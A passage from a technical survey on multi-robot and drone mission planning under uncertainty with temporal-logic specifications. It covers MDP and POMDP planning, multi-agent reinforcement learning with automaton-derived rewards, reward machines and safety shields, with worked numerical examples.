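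The plans may not have the lowest possible regret, because the planner estimates regret as if every unexplored place had the resource and evaluates only the step that advances the most tasks at once. When Liang and colleagues had it evaluate every step, it sometimes found plans with lower regret, but these cost as much or more to carry out.

### Sharing tasks among robots that may fail

For a team, the product grows with the number of robots and the number of tasks. Faruq and colleagues calculate that the joint MDP for three robots has about 8 million states on a map with 100 locations and one simple task per robot. Their method avoids building this model by planning as if the robots acted one after another. Robot 1 does some of the tasks and hands the rest to robot 2, which starts from its own position, and so on. With four robots, 100 locations and four tasks that need two automaton states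 each, the sequential model has about 4 × 100 × 2⁴ = 6,400 states, while the joint model would have 100⁴ × 2⁴, or 1.6 billion. The sequential model still grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

The planner maximises the expected number of tasks that the team completes before it breaks a safety rule. The probability of completing every task would be a poor objective here. If a locked door makes one delivery impossible, that probability is 0 under every policy, so maximising it would not favour a policy that completes the other deliveries.

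The robots act at the same time in flight, so each robot's plan is based on the most likely way the robots before it in the order will finish their tasks. If a robot fails, the whole team may run out of actions while tasks remain. The planner prepares new plans for these situations in advance, starting with the most probable. If it runs out of time, its current value for the expected number of completed tasks is still a lower bound the operator can rely on.

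Faruq and colleagues tested their method on simulated warehouses, grids and an office, usually with four robots and four tasks. In most tests, 90 percent of the locations had a 0.2 probability of disabling a robot. They compared the method with an auction in which robots bid for one task at a time. Their method was generally faster, sometimes by a factor of ten, because it had to replan less often. The auction was usually faster in the office, which had the smallest map. The expected number of completed tasks was very similar for both methods.

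The method requires independent tasks, each of which a single robot can complete, and it assumes perfect communication. It also leaves collision avoidance to the robots' local motion planners. The two drones could use it to divide up deliveries, but it would not enforce the corridor rule.

### Robots with different aims

Robots that belong to different operators may have different objectives. A *stochastic game* extends an MDP to this case by letting several players choose actions before chance determines the next state. A robust MDP can be written as such a game, with the drone and nature as opponents.

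Suppose two companies' drones reach the corridor at the same time. Each can fly in or wait, and if both fly in, they collide. The table gives each drone's probability of delivering on time, with drone 1 first.

| | Drone 2 flies | Drone 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 flies | 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| Drone 1 waits | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.70 |

If drone 1's planner treats drone 2 as an opponent, waiting guarantees a success probability of 0.70 and flying guarantees nothing. Flying with probability 0.1 and otherwise waiting raises the guarantee slightly, to 0.72. However, drone 2's operator has no reason to cause a collision. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Here, it is an equilibrium for one drone to fly while the other waits, and the drone that flies succeeds with probability 0.90 and the one that waits with probability 0.80. There are two such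 equilibria, one for each drone going first, so the companies need a priority rule. Without one, each planner may assume its own drone goes first.

### Finding places and supplies during the mission

The drones may also have to plan before they know where the clinic's landing pad is. Taheri and Aksaray give each map cell a probability for each label it might have. When a robot enters a cell, the automaton's next state depends on the label found there, so the product has a transition for each possible label, weighted by its probability.

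The planner then maximises an expected reward. It applies a penalty of β at each step and discounts future penalties by a factor of γ per step. Violating the formula carries a penalty of β/(1 − γ), the same as the total for wandering forever without finishing. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, both penalties are 100, and any flight that completes the task has a smaller total. An expected penalty below 100 therefore means that the policy has some chance of success. The robot replans when a label differs from the expected one. Taheri and Aksaray prove that the robot completes the task if its sensors correctly identify neighbouring cells and some policy always has a chance of success.

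They simulated one robot with a pick-up and delivery task on 500 maps of 6 by 6 cells. With their method, the robot completed every mission, in 9.75 moves on average. With an earlier method that did not replan, it completed only 139, because it could wait forever in a cell for a label that was not there. When replanning was added to the earlier method, the robot also completed all 500 missions, in 10.67 moves on average, though the median was slightly lower than with the new method (8.5 moves against 9).

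*Multi-robot LTL Planning Under Uncertainty* (Menghi, Garcia et al., 2018) splits a team into smaller groups to keep planning tractable when the robots know only part of their environment. *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (Kantaros, Kalluraya et al., 2020) plans for the whole team, using a *semantic map* of objects such as people, cars and poles. Each object has a normal distribution for its position and a probability for each type it might be. The formula's propositions contain probability thresholds, such as "with probability at least 0.9, the drone is within 2 m of the landing pad".

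A team can then plan to take measurements before it acts. If the sensors are linear with normally distributed errors, the planner can calculate in advance how much each measurement will reduce the uncertainty about a position. Suppose that along one axis the pad's estimated position has a standard deviation of 3 m and each measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 m. The probability that the pad is within 2 m of its estimated position is about 0.50 before any measurements, and 0.77, 0.88 and 0.94 after one, two and three. The plan therefore needs three measurements to reach the threshold of 0.9. The planner cannot predict in the same way whether an object will turn out to be a car or a pole, so the robots replan as they identify objects.

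Separate thresholds let the user demand more certainty for avoiding a pole than for reaching a pad. Like chance constraints, though, they don't give the probability that the whole mission succeeds. Taheri and Aksaray also object that a method with thresholds ignores every place below the threshold and treats all places above it alike.

Resource quantities can also be uncertain. Cardona and colleagues consider a team that repeats a CaTL mission, for example every day, without knowing at first how much of each resource each place has. Before each round, a MILP chooses routes that balance satisfying as much of the mission as possible against visiting poorly known places. The robots' measurements then update the resource estimates. In a simulation with nine robots of three types, the satisfied fraction of the mission rose from 0 to 100 percent in seven rounds. The method suits a recurring mission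 better than one urgent delivery. Cardona and colleagues also assume that resources return to their original levels after each round, and their robots don't change plans mid-round if a place has less than expected.

### When the drone doesn't know where it is

In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the drone receives an observation, such as a noisy position fix, instead of the state. The best action can depend on the whole history of actions and observations. With four actions and three possible observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by 12, so there are about 62 billion after ten steps. A belief, which is a probability distribution over states, summarises a history, but beliefs are continuous, and different histories can lead to different beliefs.

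Suilen and colleagues note that computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable if the task has no time limit. Whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 is decidable, but takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is easier if the drone sees its own position and is unsure only which of a few complete models is correct, for example one for calm days and one for stormy days. Such a *multi-environment MDP* is a special case of both a robust MDP and a POMDP. Deciding whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 is then PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may still take exponential time.

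Planners for continuous motion usually restrict the form of the belief. *Planning with SiMBA* (Ho, Sunberg and Lahijanian, 2022) assumes that a single robot's belief is always a normal distribution. Even then, a state with six numbers for position and velocity needs another 21 for the variances and covariances. For two drones together, the state has 12 numbers and the variances and covariances add 78. The method first finds a route using a simplified model of the robot and its uncertainty, then focuses the search for a full plan around that route. This made planning significantly faster in the paper's tests. The method is probabilistically complete, but it needs motion and sensor models that are linear or can be approximated as linear.

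Negation can be misleading when propositions are defined over beliefs. Suppose "in the no-fly zone" counts as true if its probability is above 0.99. Its negation then holds for a drone that is in the zone with probability 0.98. Ho and colleagues therefore add a separate proposition that holds only if the drone is outside the zone with high probability.

### How much depends on the numbers

The main objection to the probabilistic approach is that the probabilities may be wrong or unavailable. Liang and colleagues point out that nobody has these probabilities when a team explores a place for the first time. Regret planning over possible locations doesn't need probabilities, but it still needs a complete list of the possibilities.

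Sometimes a rough estimate is enough to choose a route. If the corridor succeeds with probability 0.90, the detour is better whenever each exposed leg succeeds with probability above √0.90, or about 0.949, so the operator doesn't need to know whether the true value is 0.96 or 0.98. Storm supports this kind of analysis for larger models by treating unknown probabilities as parameters.

If the choice is sensitive to the estimates, a robust MDP gives a guarantee that holds for every value in the stated ranges. But someone has to justify the ranges, and if they come from test flights, they hold only with a certain confidence. The range of possible success probabilities for the whole mission also widens as legs are added. If a mission has ten legs that each succeed with a probability between 0.90 and 0.99, its success probability lies between 0.35 and 0.90, and a planner that relies on the lower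 figure may reject a mission that would usually succeed.

Ranges also don't help with an outcome that is missing from the model. If the model has no transition for a motor failure, no choice of probabilities within the ranges will add one. Robust value iteration usually requires the set of possible transitions to stay the same throughout the range.

Faruq and colleagues' joint model assumes that the drones' risks are independent. If that assumption is wrong, using wider probability ranges for each drone does not correct it. Suppose two drones carry the same medicine through the corridor at different times, and each succeeds with probability 0.90. At least one arrives with probability 0.99 if their risks are independent, but only 0.90 if a single storm front decides both flights. To account for this, the designer has to add the storm to the joint state, which makes the model larger and requires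 an estimate of how likely the storm is.

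## Learning a team's behaviour from its formula

Every method so far needs a model that at least lists the possible outcomes of each action. Sometimes nobody can write one, because the wind between the buildings is too irregular or a drone's sensors return a laser scan instead of one of six regions. In *reinforcement learning*, the drones try actions, observe what happens and adjust their policies to collect more *reward*, a number they receive at each step. *Model-free* methods do this without estimating the transition probabilities. They need many trials, in a simulator or in the air, and a reward that matches the task. The formula can supply this reward, so nobody has to design it by hand.

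### From the automaton to a reward

A common model-free method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it updates the estimate by

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α sets how far one trial moves the estimate, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The update resembles value iteration, but it uses the next state that occurred instead of averaging over all possible ones. Suppose the estimate for flying from the corridor to the clinic is 0.5, α is 0.1, and a delivery earns a reward of 1 and ends the trial. A success raises the estimate to 0.55, and a failure lowers it to 0.45. The drone is not given the true probability of success, 0.90, but after many trials its estimate fluctuates around that value.

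Because the right move can depend on the history, the learner runs the automaton during the flight and adds its current state to the drone's observations. With the four-state automaton for "pick up, then deliver", the drone receives a reward of 1 when the automaton moves from "carrying" to "delivered". For a patrol, it receives a reward each time the automaton passes through an accepting state. The drone then learns in the product without anyone having to build it in advance. It must still recognise the labels, because the automaton cannot advance unless the drone detects that it has reached the pharmacy.

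Such rewards are rare, because a drone that moves at random on a large map may almost never visit the pharmacy and then the clinic. It then has almost no reward to learn from. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, address this for a single robot by adding the current subgoal to its observations and relabelling failed attempts. For example, a flight that set out for the clinic but ended at the charger is relabelled as a successful attempt to reach the charger. They tested the learned behaviour on a real robot arm in a cluttered, cabinet-like space.

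### A faulty translation and its replacement

A delivery happens once, but LTL formulas in general describe infinite traces. In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues translated such formulas into deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets and accepts a trace if, for some pair, the run visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. According to *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this first approach derived positive and negative rewards directly from the acceptance condition.

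The translation fails, as *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) states, and the penalties are one reason. Ten visits to the second set do no harm, but infinitely many make the run fail, and no fixed penalty works for both cases in every environment.

The replacement is the *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*, which has no rejecting sets. Its only nondeterministic choices are jumps from its first part to its second, which contains all the accepting states and which it never leaves. For FG charger₁ ("from some point on, drone 1 stays at the charger"), the automaton waits in the first part until it jumps. After the jump, the drone must stay at the charger, and any label without charger₁ leads to failure. The learner treats the jump as an extra action. It fails if it jumps too early and gets no reward if it never jumps, so it learns to jump once the drone has settled at the charger.

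This kind of automaton can represent any LTL formula and is still used, for example in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). But the 2018 method of deriving rewards from it turned the task into reaching a single target. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* that the reward then arrives very late on average, which requires long training episodes. They propose earlier rewards that amount to a modified form of discounting.

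### How discounting can reverse a choice

Ordinary discounting can make a learner prefer the wrong route. Suppose the corridor takes 2 time steps and succeeds with probability 0.90, while a detour takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.96. If a delivery after n steps earns a reward of γⁿ, the expected rewards are 0.90γ² for the corridor and 0.96γ¹⁰ for the detour.

| Discount γ | Corridor | Detour | Learned choice |
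|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.812 | 0.575 | Corridor |
| 0.999 | 0.898 | 0.950 | Detour |

The detour satisfies the formula more often whatever the discount is, but the drone chooses it only when the discount γ is above about 0.992, the value at which γ⁸ = 0.90/0.96. The designer can't calculate this threshold in advance, because it depends on the probabilities that the drone has to learn. If the detour's success probability were 0.901, even a discount of 0.999 would be too low. A discount closer to 1 also slows learning, since rewards far in the future then affect every estimate.

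*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) applies the discount only at steps that give a reward, so the length of the flight no longer matters. After a delivery, the automaton stays in its accepting state and gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 20 when γ = 0.95. The corridor therefore has a value of 0.90 × 20 = 18, and the detour has a value of 0.96 × 20 = 19.2.

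The discount γ still has to be high enough for tasks in which a run can earn rewards and then fail. Suppose one patrol policy always completes ten rounds and then crashes, while another patrols forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise never completes a round. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 6.5 and the second 5, although the first never satisfies the formula. With γ = 0.99, the first is worth 9.6 and the second 50. Hammond and colleagues prove that a high enough discount always exists, but how high it must be again depends on the unknown environment.

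Leaving most steps undiscounted creates another problem, which Hammond and colleagues say earlier papers failed to mention. Suppose a drone shuttles between the depot and the charger without earning a reward. Without a discount, the two locations have the same value. If both estimates start at 0.5, updating each from the other leaves them at 0.5 forever, although the true value is 0. The remedy is to delay updating these states until the drone earns a reward or reaches a state with an estimated value of 0.

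This scheme gives a fast and a slow flight the same value if they are equally likely to succeed. Hammond and colleagues therefore also learn an ordinary discounted value and use it only to choose between policies that satisfy the specifications equally well.

### Deliveries that continue during training

Learning from a reward can eventually produce a good policy, but it doesn't prevent failures during learning. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) describes, for example, a simulated drone that had to keep making deliveries while it learned which parts of an 8 by 8 grid were worth monitoring. In every 62-step episode, it had to visit the pick-up point, then either of two delivery points, then its base, with a limit of 20 steps for each leg.

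The drone didn't know its transition probabilities, only which outcomes were possible and that each move would work as intended with probability at least 1 − ε. Suppose it is d moves from finishing the task and has k steps left. Each unintended move costs at most two steps, one wasted and one to make up the lost ground. If it heads straight for the goal, it therefore finishes in time with probability at least

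Σ C(k, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to (k − d)/2, rounded down,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i steps out of k. With ε = 0.1, d = 2 and k = 4, the drone can afford one unintended move, and the bound is 0.656 + 0.292 = 0.948. With only two steps left, it is 0.81. The drone may explore only with actions after which this bound stays above the required probability, even for the worst possible next state. If no such action remains, it heads for the goal.

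With a required probability of 0.7, the drone completed its deliveries in 85.3 percent of 400,000 episodes. Plain Q-learning with a reward for completing the task succeeded in 35.8 percent. That figure includes all the early failures, and the plain learner eventually found a shortest route, so the comparison reflects how often the drone succeeded during training rather than the quality of the final policy.

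The guarantee also lowers the monitoring reward. When Aksaray and colleagues assumed ε = 0.2 although the true value was 0.1, the success rate rose from 83.9 to 99.0 percent, but the average reward near the end of training fell from 193.9 to 130.6. They left teams to future work. Other methods block unsafe actions during training, which requires some knowledge of what each action can do.

### What changes with a team

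When several drones learn at once, each drone's environment changes as the others learn. Suppose drone 1 gets through a corridor with probability 0.90 if drone 2 stays out, and always fails if drone 2 enters at the same time. If drone 2 enters in 10 percent of trials, drone 1 succeeds with probability 0.81. If drone 2 then learns to use the corridor and enters in 80 percent of trials, that probability falls to 0.18. Drone 1's earlier experience is now misleading, and both drones may abandon the corridor and later return to it at the same time. Q-learning's usual convergence proof assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it no longer applies to either drone.

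A single learner that controls the whole team avoids this problem, but it must choose among joint actions. With five actions per drone, two drones have 25 joint actions and ten have about 9.8 million.

A learner can model each agent separately if the agents don't influence each other's motion. A benchmark in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) has two delivery drones in wind on a 5 by 5 by 5 grid, each with six possible moves. Each drone's drift depends only on its own position and move, so a learner needs estimates for 125 × 6 = 750 combinations per drone. Modelling the pair jointly would require 750² = 562,500. The drones must still avoid each other, but a planner can use the learned model of the wind to account for that.

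Sharing the credit is a separate difficulty. If the team earns a reward only when every task is complete, a drone that does its part perfectly earns nothing when another fails. If two untrained drones each complete their own delivery in 1 percent of trials, independently, they earn the shared reward in about one trial in 10,000. Rewarding each drone only for its own delivery makes rewards more frequent, but then neither drone is rewarded for making way for the other.

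### Several formulas, several learners

Hammond and colleagues' algorithm, ALMANAC, was the first with a proof of convergence for learning policies for several agents and several LTL specifications. It works on a *product game*, in which each state combines the joint state with the current state of each specification's automaton. As in the single-drone case, the algorithm never builds this product explicitly.

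Each specification has a weight, and the team maximises the weighted sum of the satisfaction probabilities. Suppose a delivery has a weight of 0.7 and a patrol a weight of 0.3. A policy that satisfies them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.83, so the team should learn the second. Giving a safety rule such as the corridor rule its own weight is risky, because the team may learn to break the rule to make more deliveries. If the designer joins the rule to the delivery with "and" instead, a delivery that breaks the rule at least doesn't count.

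ALMANAC is an *actor-critic* method. The critic estimates how well the current joint policy satisfies the specifications, and the actors, one per agent, adjust their policies to increase that estimate. The algorithm deals with the moving target by making the critic learn faster than the actors, so that the policies are nearly constant while the critic learns.

If each agent stores only its own policy, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, which is a Nash equilibrium between the agents. This equilibrium can be worse than the global optimum. Suppose two drones must carry a crate together and succeed with probability 0.90 through the corridor, 0.80 by the detour, and never if they separate. Once both take the detour, neither gains by switching alone. The team can reach the global optimum only if each agent stores the whole team's policy. The agents also share a random seed so that they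 all draw the same joint action, and each performs its own part.

The proof holds in the limit of infinite training, so it does not bound the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy. Some error may remain if the policies are too simple to represent the best behaviour. The proof also assumes that the team can reach any product state from any other under every policy. The delivery automaton meets this condition only if restarts count as transitions, because no other transitions lead out of "delivered" or "failed".

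Hammond and colleagues then compared the learned policies with the best possible ones. They generated ten random games for each combination of one to five agents, one or two specifications and various numbers of states, and trained for 5,000 episodes. They used the model checker PRISM to compute exact probabilities, because a team may obey an "always" formula in every step of a sample run and still be certain to break it eventually. The average shortfall in success probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.54 across the reported combinations, with a mean of about 0.21.

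The shortfall did not rise steadily with the number of agents or states, but the comparison covers only small games. PRISM could not finish any game with 1,024 states within 12 hours and 16 GB of memory, and with five agents and two specifications it finished no game with more than 32 states. Hammond and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

### Splitting a reward machine

Another approach gives each agent a smaller task. A *reward machine* is a deterministic automaton whose transitions carry rewards, and the objective is the discounted sum of the rewards collected. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) give the example of a robot on a grid that earns 1 for reaching a goal cell without first entering a burning cell. They also prove that a finite number of samples is enough to learn a nearly optimal policy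 for such an objective, which is not true of LTL objectives over infinite traces.

*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary et al., 2020) splits a team's reward machine into a smaller one for each agent. Suppose drone 1 carries medicine from the pharmacy to the charger, where drone 2 takes it over and flies it to the clinic. The team's machine tracks the pick-up, handover and delivery, in that order. Drone 1's machine tracks only the pick-up and handover, and drone 2's only the handover and delivery. While learning, drone 2 needs to observe only its own situation and whether the handover has happened, not drone 1's position.

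A careless split can reward the wrong behaviour. Without the handover in its machine, drone 2 would earn its reward by flying to the clinic carrying nothing. Neary and Wu give conditions, which a program can check, that guarantee the team's task is complete whenever all the agents have completed their parts. In three simulated settings with discrete states, their method found a successful team policy about ten times as fast as a centralized learner. It also clearly outperformed independent Q-learning agents.

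This eases both problems of team learning, because each agent has its own reward and sees only a simplified version of its teammates. But the split has to exist, and the corridor rule, for example, cannot be split exactly into one rule per drone. A new mission also needs a new machine and new training.

### Following formulas not seen in training

Recent methods train a team once and then give it new formulas. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025), each agent's policy takes as input the current situation and the automata of every agent's task. The automata shrink as the agents make progress, so "reach token 6, then token 8" becomes "reach token 8" once the agent has reached token 6. Each agent can therefore see what its teammates still have to do and decide whether to help.

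The method, called ACC-MARL, handles the credit problem by giving each agent a bonus for finishing its own task. Let Φ be 1 if the agent has finished its task and 0 otherwise. At each step, the agent earns the team's reward plus γ · Φ(next) − Φ(now). With γ = 0.99, it gains 0.99 on finishing and loses 0.01 at each later step, so over a long run the deductions cancel the bonus. Yalcinkaya and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that bonuses of this form do not change which policy is best. Without the bonus, all of their teams stayed stuck in poor solutions.

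They tested teams of two and four agents on grids where one agent must stand on a button to open a door for another. The agents learned to hold doors open for each other, and an agent without a task of its own opened a door so that its teammate could take a shorter route. Longer tasks were harder. In one layout with four agents, the success rate for visiting places in order fell from 0.75 for automata of up to five states, the size used in training, to 0.48 for automata of up to ten. The method requires every agent to observe the whole environment, and it covers only tasks that end.

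A newer method, *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, October 2026), separates coordination from motion. It gives each agent an LTL formula and adds requirements on the order of events and the number of agents involved. "α Req β" means that β must happen before α first does, and "Sync" requires at least m agents to satisfy a condition at the same moment. The corridor rule becomes ¬Sync[{1, 2}, corridor, 2]. All of these requirements translate into ordinary LTL.

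A central planner breaks each formula into a sequence of subtasks of the form "reach this, avoid that". It then samples combinations of subtasks from different formulas and rejects any that would send an agent to a target another formula currently forbids. The agents carry out the subtasks with policies that they learned earlier from random subtasks, each with its own reward. They need no shared reward, because the planner handles coordination. The planner runs again whenever an automaton changes state. In one simulated mission, agent 0 was ready for the green region at step 102, but the formula required agent 1 to reach the magenta region first, so the planner kept agent 0 away until that happened at step 289.

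Guo and colleagues compared SpecMAGIC with ACC-MARL in a simulation where three robots with laser sensors drive among coloured regions. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula and the share that violated it. The remaining runs timed out before doing either.

| Unseen tasks for three agents | ACC-MARL: satisfied | ACC-MARL: violated | SpecMAGIC: satisfied | SpecMAGIC: violated |
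|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Longer individual tasks | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Individual tasks with order and number requirements | Not supported | Not supported | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Longer tasks with such requirements | Not supported | Not supported | 0.83 | 0.08 |

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the test suits SpecMAGIC better. ACC-MARL's own experiments used only grids, and this test required continuous steering. ACC-MARL also needs no central planner during the mission, while SpecMAGIC's must stay in contact with every robot.

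The planner scales well to larger teams. For ten agents, the automaton of the whole specification had more than 118,000 states and was still incomplete after an hour, while the planner took 8.6 seconds and built a search tree of about 13 nodes. The learned policies scale less well. Success fell slightly as teams grew, and more noticeably when a team had more agents than in training, because the robots got in each other's way.

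SpecMAGIC also accepts patrols and other tasks that never end. When these tasks included order and number requirements, 16 percent of runs violated the formula within 2,000 steps, compared with 5 percent for individual tasks alone. Guo and colleagues prove that the planner is sound and probabilistically complete, assuming that the robots complete each subtask without touching what they should avoid. The policies learned to do so only through rewards and penalties, so a drone team trained this way could collide in the corridor even with a correct plan.

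## Checking every action while the team is running

Raising the penalty for collisions doesn't reliably stop a learned policy from causing them. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) tested this approach on pairs of simulated robots that learned by independent Q-learning. Even high penalties could not guarantee collision-free runs, and on two of the four maps the robots learned to give up on reaching their targets.

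Runtime checking puts a second component between the policy and the drones. As long as this component stops every action that could lead to a violation, the policy can be anything, even a neural network that nobody can analyse. Only this component has to be proved correct, and it can be much simpler than the policy because it handles the safety formula but not speed, cost or delivery.

### Building a shield

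When the drones choose from a finite list of actions, this component is a *shield*. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one as follows:

1. Translate the safety formula into a deterministic automaton that enters a failure state as soon as the trace has a bad prefix.
2. Combine the automaton with a model that lists what may happen after each action. The result is a game between the drone and its environment.
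3. Compute the winning region, the states from which the drone can avoid the failure state forever.
4. In each state of the winning region, allow exactly those actions whose every possible outcome is also in the region.

The corridor is outside the winning region of the earlier game for G ¬nofly₁, so once the drone enters it, no strategy can guarantee that the drone will avoid the no-fly zone. The shield therefore acts at the pharmacy, where it blocks the move into the corridor but allows the drone to wait or fly back to the depot.

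Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this kind of foresight with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. The automaton tracks how long the valve has had its current setting. The whole game has 602 states.

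*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes the model as an MDP in which possibilities replace probabilities, so it needs no exact probabilities. As in worst-case planning, the shield is therefore correct for any gust probability, but it blocks the corridor even when a gust is very unlikely. Shields with a risk threshold can allow actions with a small risk, but they need estimated probabilities or, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets of possible probabilities.

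Within these limits, the shield interferes as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The shield also always leaves the drone at least one allowed action.

A shield can act before the policy, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or after it, by replacing unsafe choices. A shield that replaces actions also works with a trained policy, without retraining it. During training, the learner can either receive a penalty for the blocked action or assign it the reward earned by the replacement. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

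### One unsafe pair of actions

Suppose both drones hover beside the empty corridor on a windless day, and each can wait (0) or fly in (1). Of the four joint actions, only (1,1) breaks the corridor rule. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses an abstract version of this case to explain why teams are difficult to shield.

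| Arrangement | Joint actions allowed |
|---|---|
| One central shield | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) |
| Two separate shields | (0,0) |
| Two shields, with drone 2 obliged to wait | (0,0), (1,0) |

A central shield checks both drones' choices together before either moves, so it can allow all three safe pairs of actions, but the drones must stay in contact with it. A separate shield for drone 1 can let it enter the corridor only if that is safe whatever drone 2 does. It isn't, and the same is true for drone 2, so neither ever enters.

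The corridor rule therefore cannot be split exactly between two shields, just as it cannot be split into two local formulas. Separate shields permit every combination of individually allowed actions, a *Cartesian product* such as {0, 1} × {0}, so at best they fix in advance which drone gives way.

### Central shields and shields for parts of the map

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' central shield checks each joint action and, if it is unsafe, changes the actions of as few robots as possible. They tested it with two robots on four grid maps, using a learning algorithm that takes the other robot into account only where conflicts occur. Without a shield, there were on average 0.2 to 0.9 collisions in the evaluation after training. With a shield there were none, and the robots often reached their targets sooner. The table gives the average number of steps.

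| Map | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.66 | 7.03 | 7.31 |
| Pentagon | 10.96 | 12.08 | 13.20 |
| MIT | 42.93 | 28.38 | 29.96 |
| SUNY | 13.97 | 11.97 | 14.02 |

A central shield covers the joint state of all the robots, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of robots. On these maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two robots. Each of their *factored* shields covers one block of the map, such as 3 by 3 cells, and the robots currently in it. A robot may cross into another block only if the shields for both blocks allow it, and otherwise it waits.

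With factored shields, four robots had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without the shields, they had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in another. In the second task, the unshielded team earned higher rewards despite its collisions. Brorholt and colleagues object that dividing the map saves little computation if many robots interact at once. The robots also need to communicate with the shields.

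*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes the need for communication by splitting a central shield into one shield per robot. As Adalat and colleagues describe the method, it starts from one safe joint action and adds an individual action only if every resulting combination is safe. Starting from (0,0) in the corridor example, it could add "fly in" for drone 1, but it could not then add it for drone 2. Drone 1 would have right of way even if drone 2 had the more urgent delivery.

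In several tasks, Melcer and colleagues' robots did about as well as robots with a central shield. Melcer (2024) reports no collisions in grid worlds during training or evaluation, compared with thousands during training without a shield. However, the method works by splitting a central shield, so it still requires the computation needed to build one.

Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) point out in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* that shields for teams have also usually assumed that all robots observe the same things. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) drops this assumption. Each robot's shield tracks the set of states that the central shield could be in, given what that robot has observed. A robot with less information generally has to be more cautious.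 For example, a drone that can't tell whether the corridor is empty has to stay out.

### Guarantees in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield. Their main example is a line of cars in which each car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 m. Separate shields don't exist for most of the cars, because a car hit from behind stops and can no longer control its gap to the car ahead.

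The solution is to build the shields in order, from the rear of the line to the front. The rear car's shield guarantees that the rear car never hits the second car. The second car's shield can assume this and guarantees that the second car never hits the third. This is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a technique from program verification.

In general, each agent i has a guarantee φᵢ. Its shield must enforce φᵢ in a model that leaves out every action that would break φ₁, …, φᵢ₋₁. If all the shields do this and together always leave the team at least one joint action, the team satisfies every guarantee. Each shield relies only on guarantees earlier in the order, which prevents circular reasoning like that in the case of the two drones in each other's downwash.

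Ordered shields can take far less time to compute than a central shield. For three cars with a maximum gap of 200 m, Brorholt and colleagues had completed less than 3 percent of the central shield's computation after 12 hours. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes and the ordered shields took 3 seconds. At 200 m, a single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it protected a line of ten cars because the following cars are all alike.

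The cars with shields had no violations in the evaluation, but they followed at a greater distance. The score was the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds, and lower was better. The best team with shields scored 26,435, while the best team without them scored 16,854 by driving very close together and risking a crash.

Someone must also find suitable guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". They wrote theirs by hand for the cars and for a chemical plant with ten production units, and both cases had a natural order.

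### Contracts certified together

Sometimes there is no such order. Suppose two drones carry a crate together, and each can stay level only while the other does. If the guarantees are "drone 1 stays level" and "drone 2 stays level", neither drone can give its guarantee first.

In June 2026, Adalat and colleagues presented a method that checks all the guarantees at once. A *contract* gives each agent an obligation, which is a local safety formula. The method translates each obligation into an automaton and combines the automata with the environment to form a product. A state of the product is (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the state of the environment and qᵢ records the progress of agent i's obligation.

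The method then computes a fixed point. W₀ contains every product state. Wₖ₊₁ contains each state that meets two conditions:

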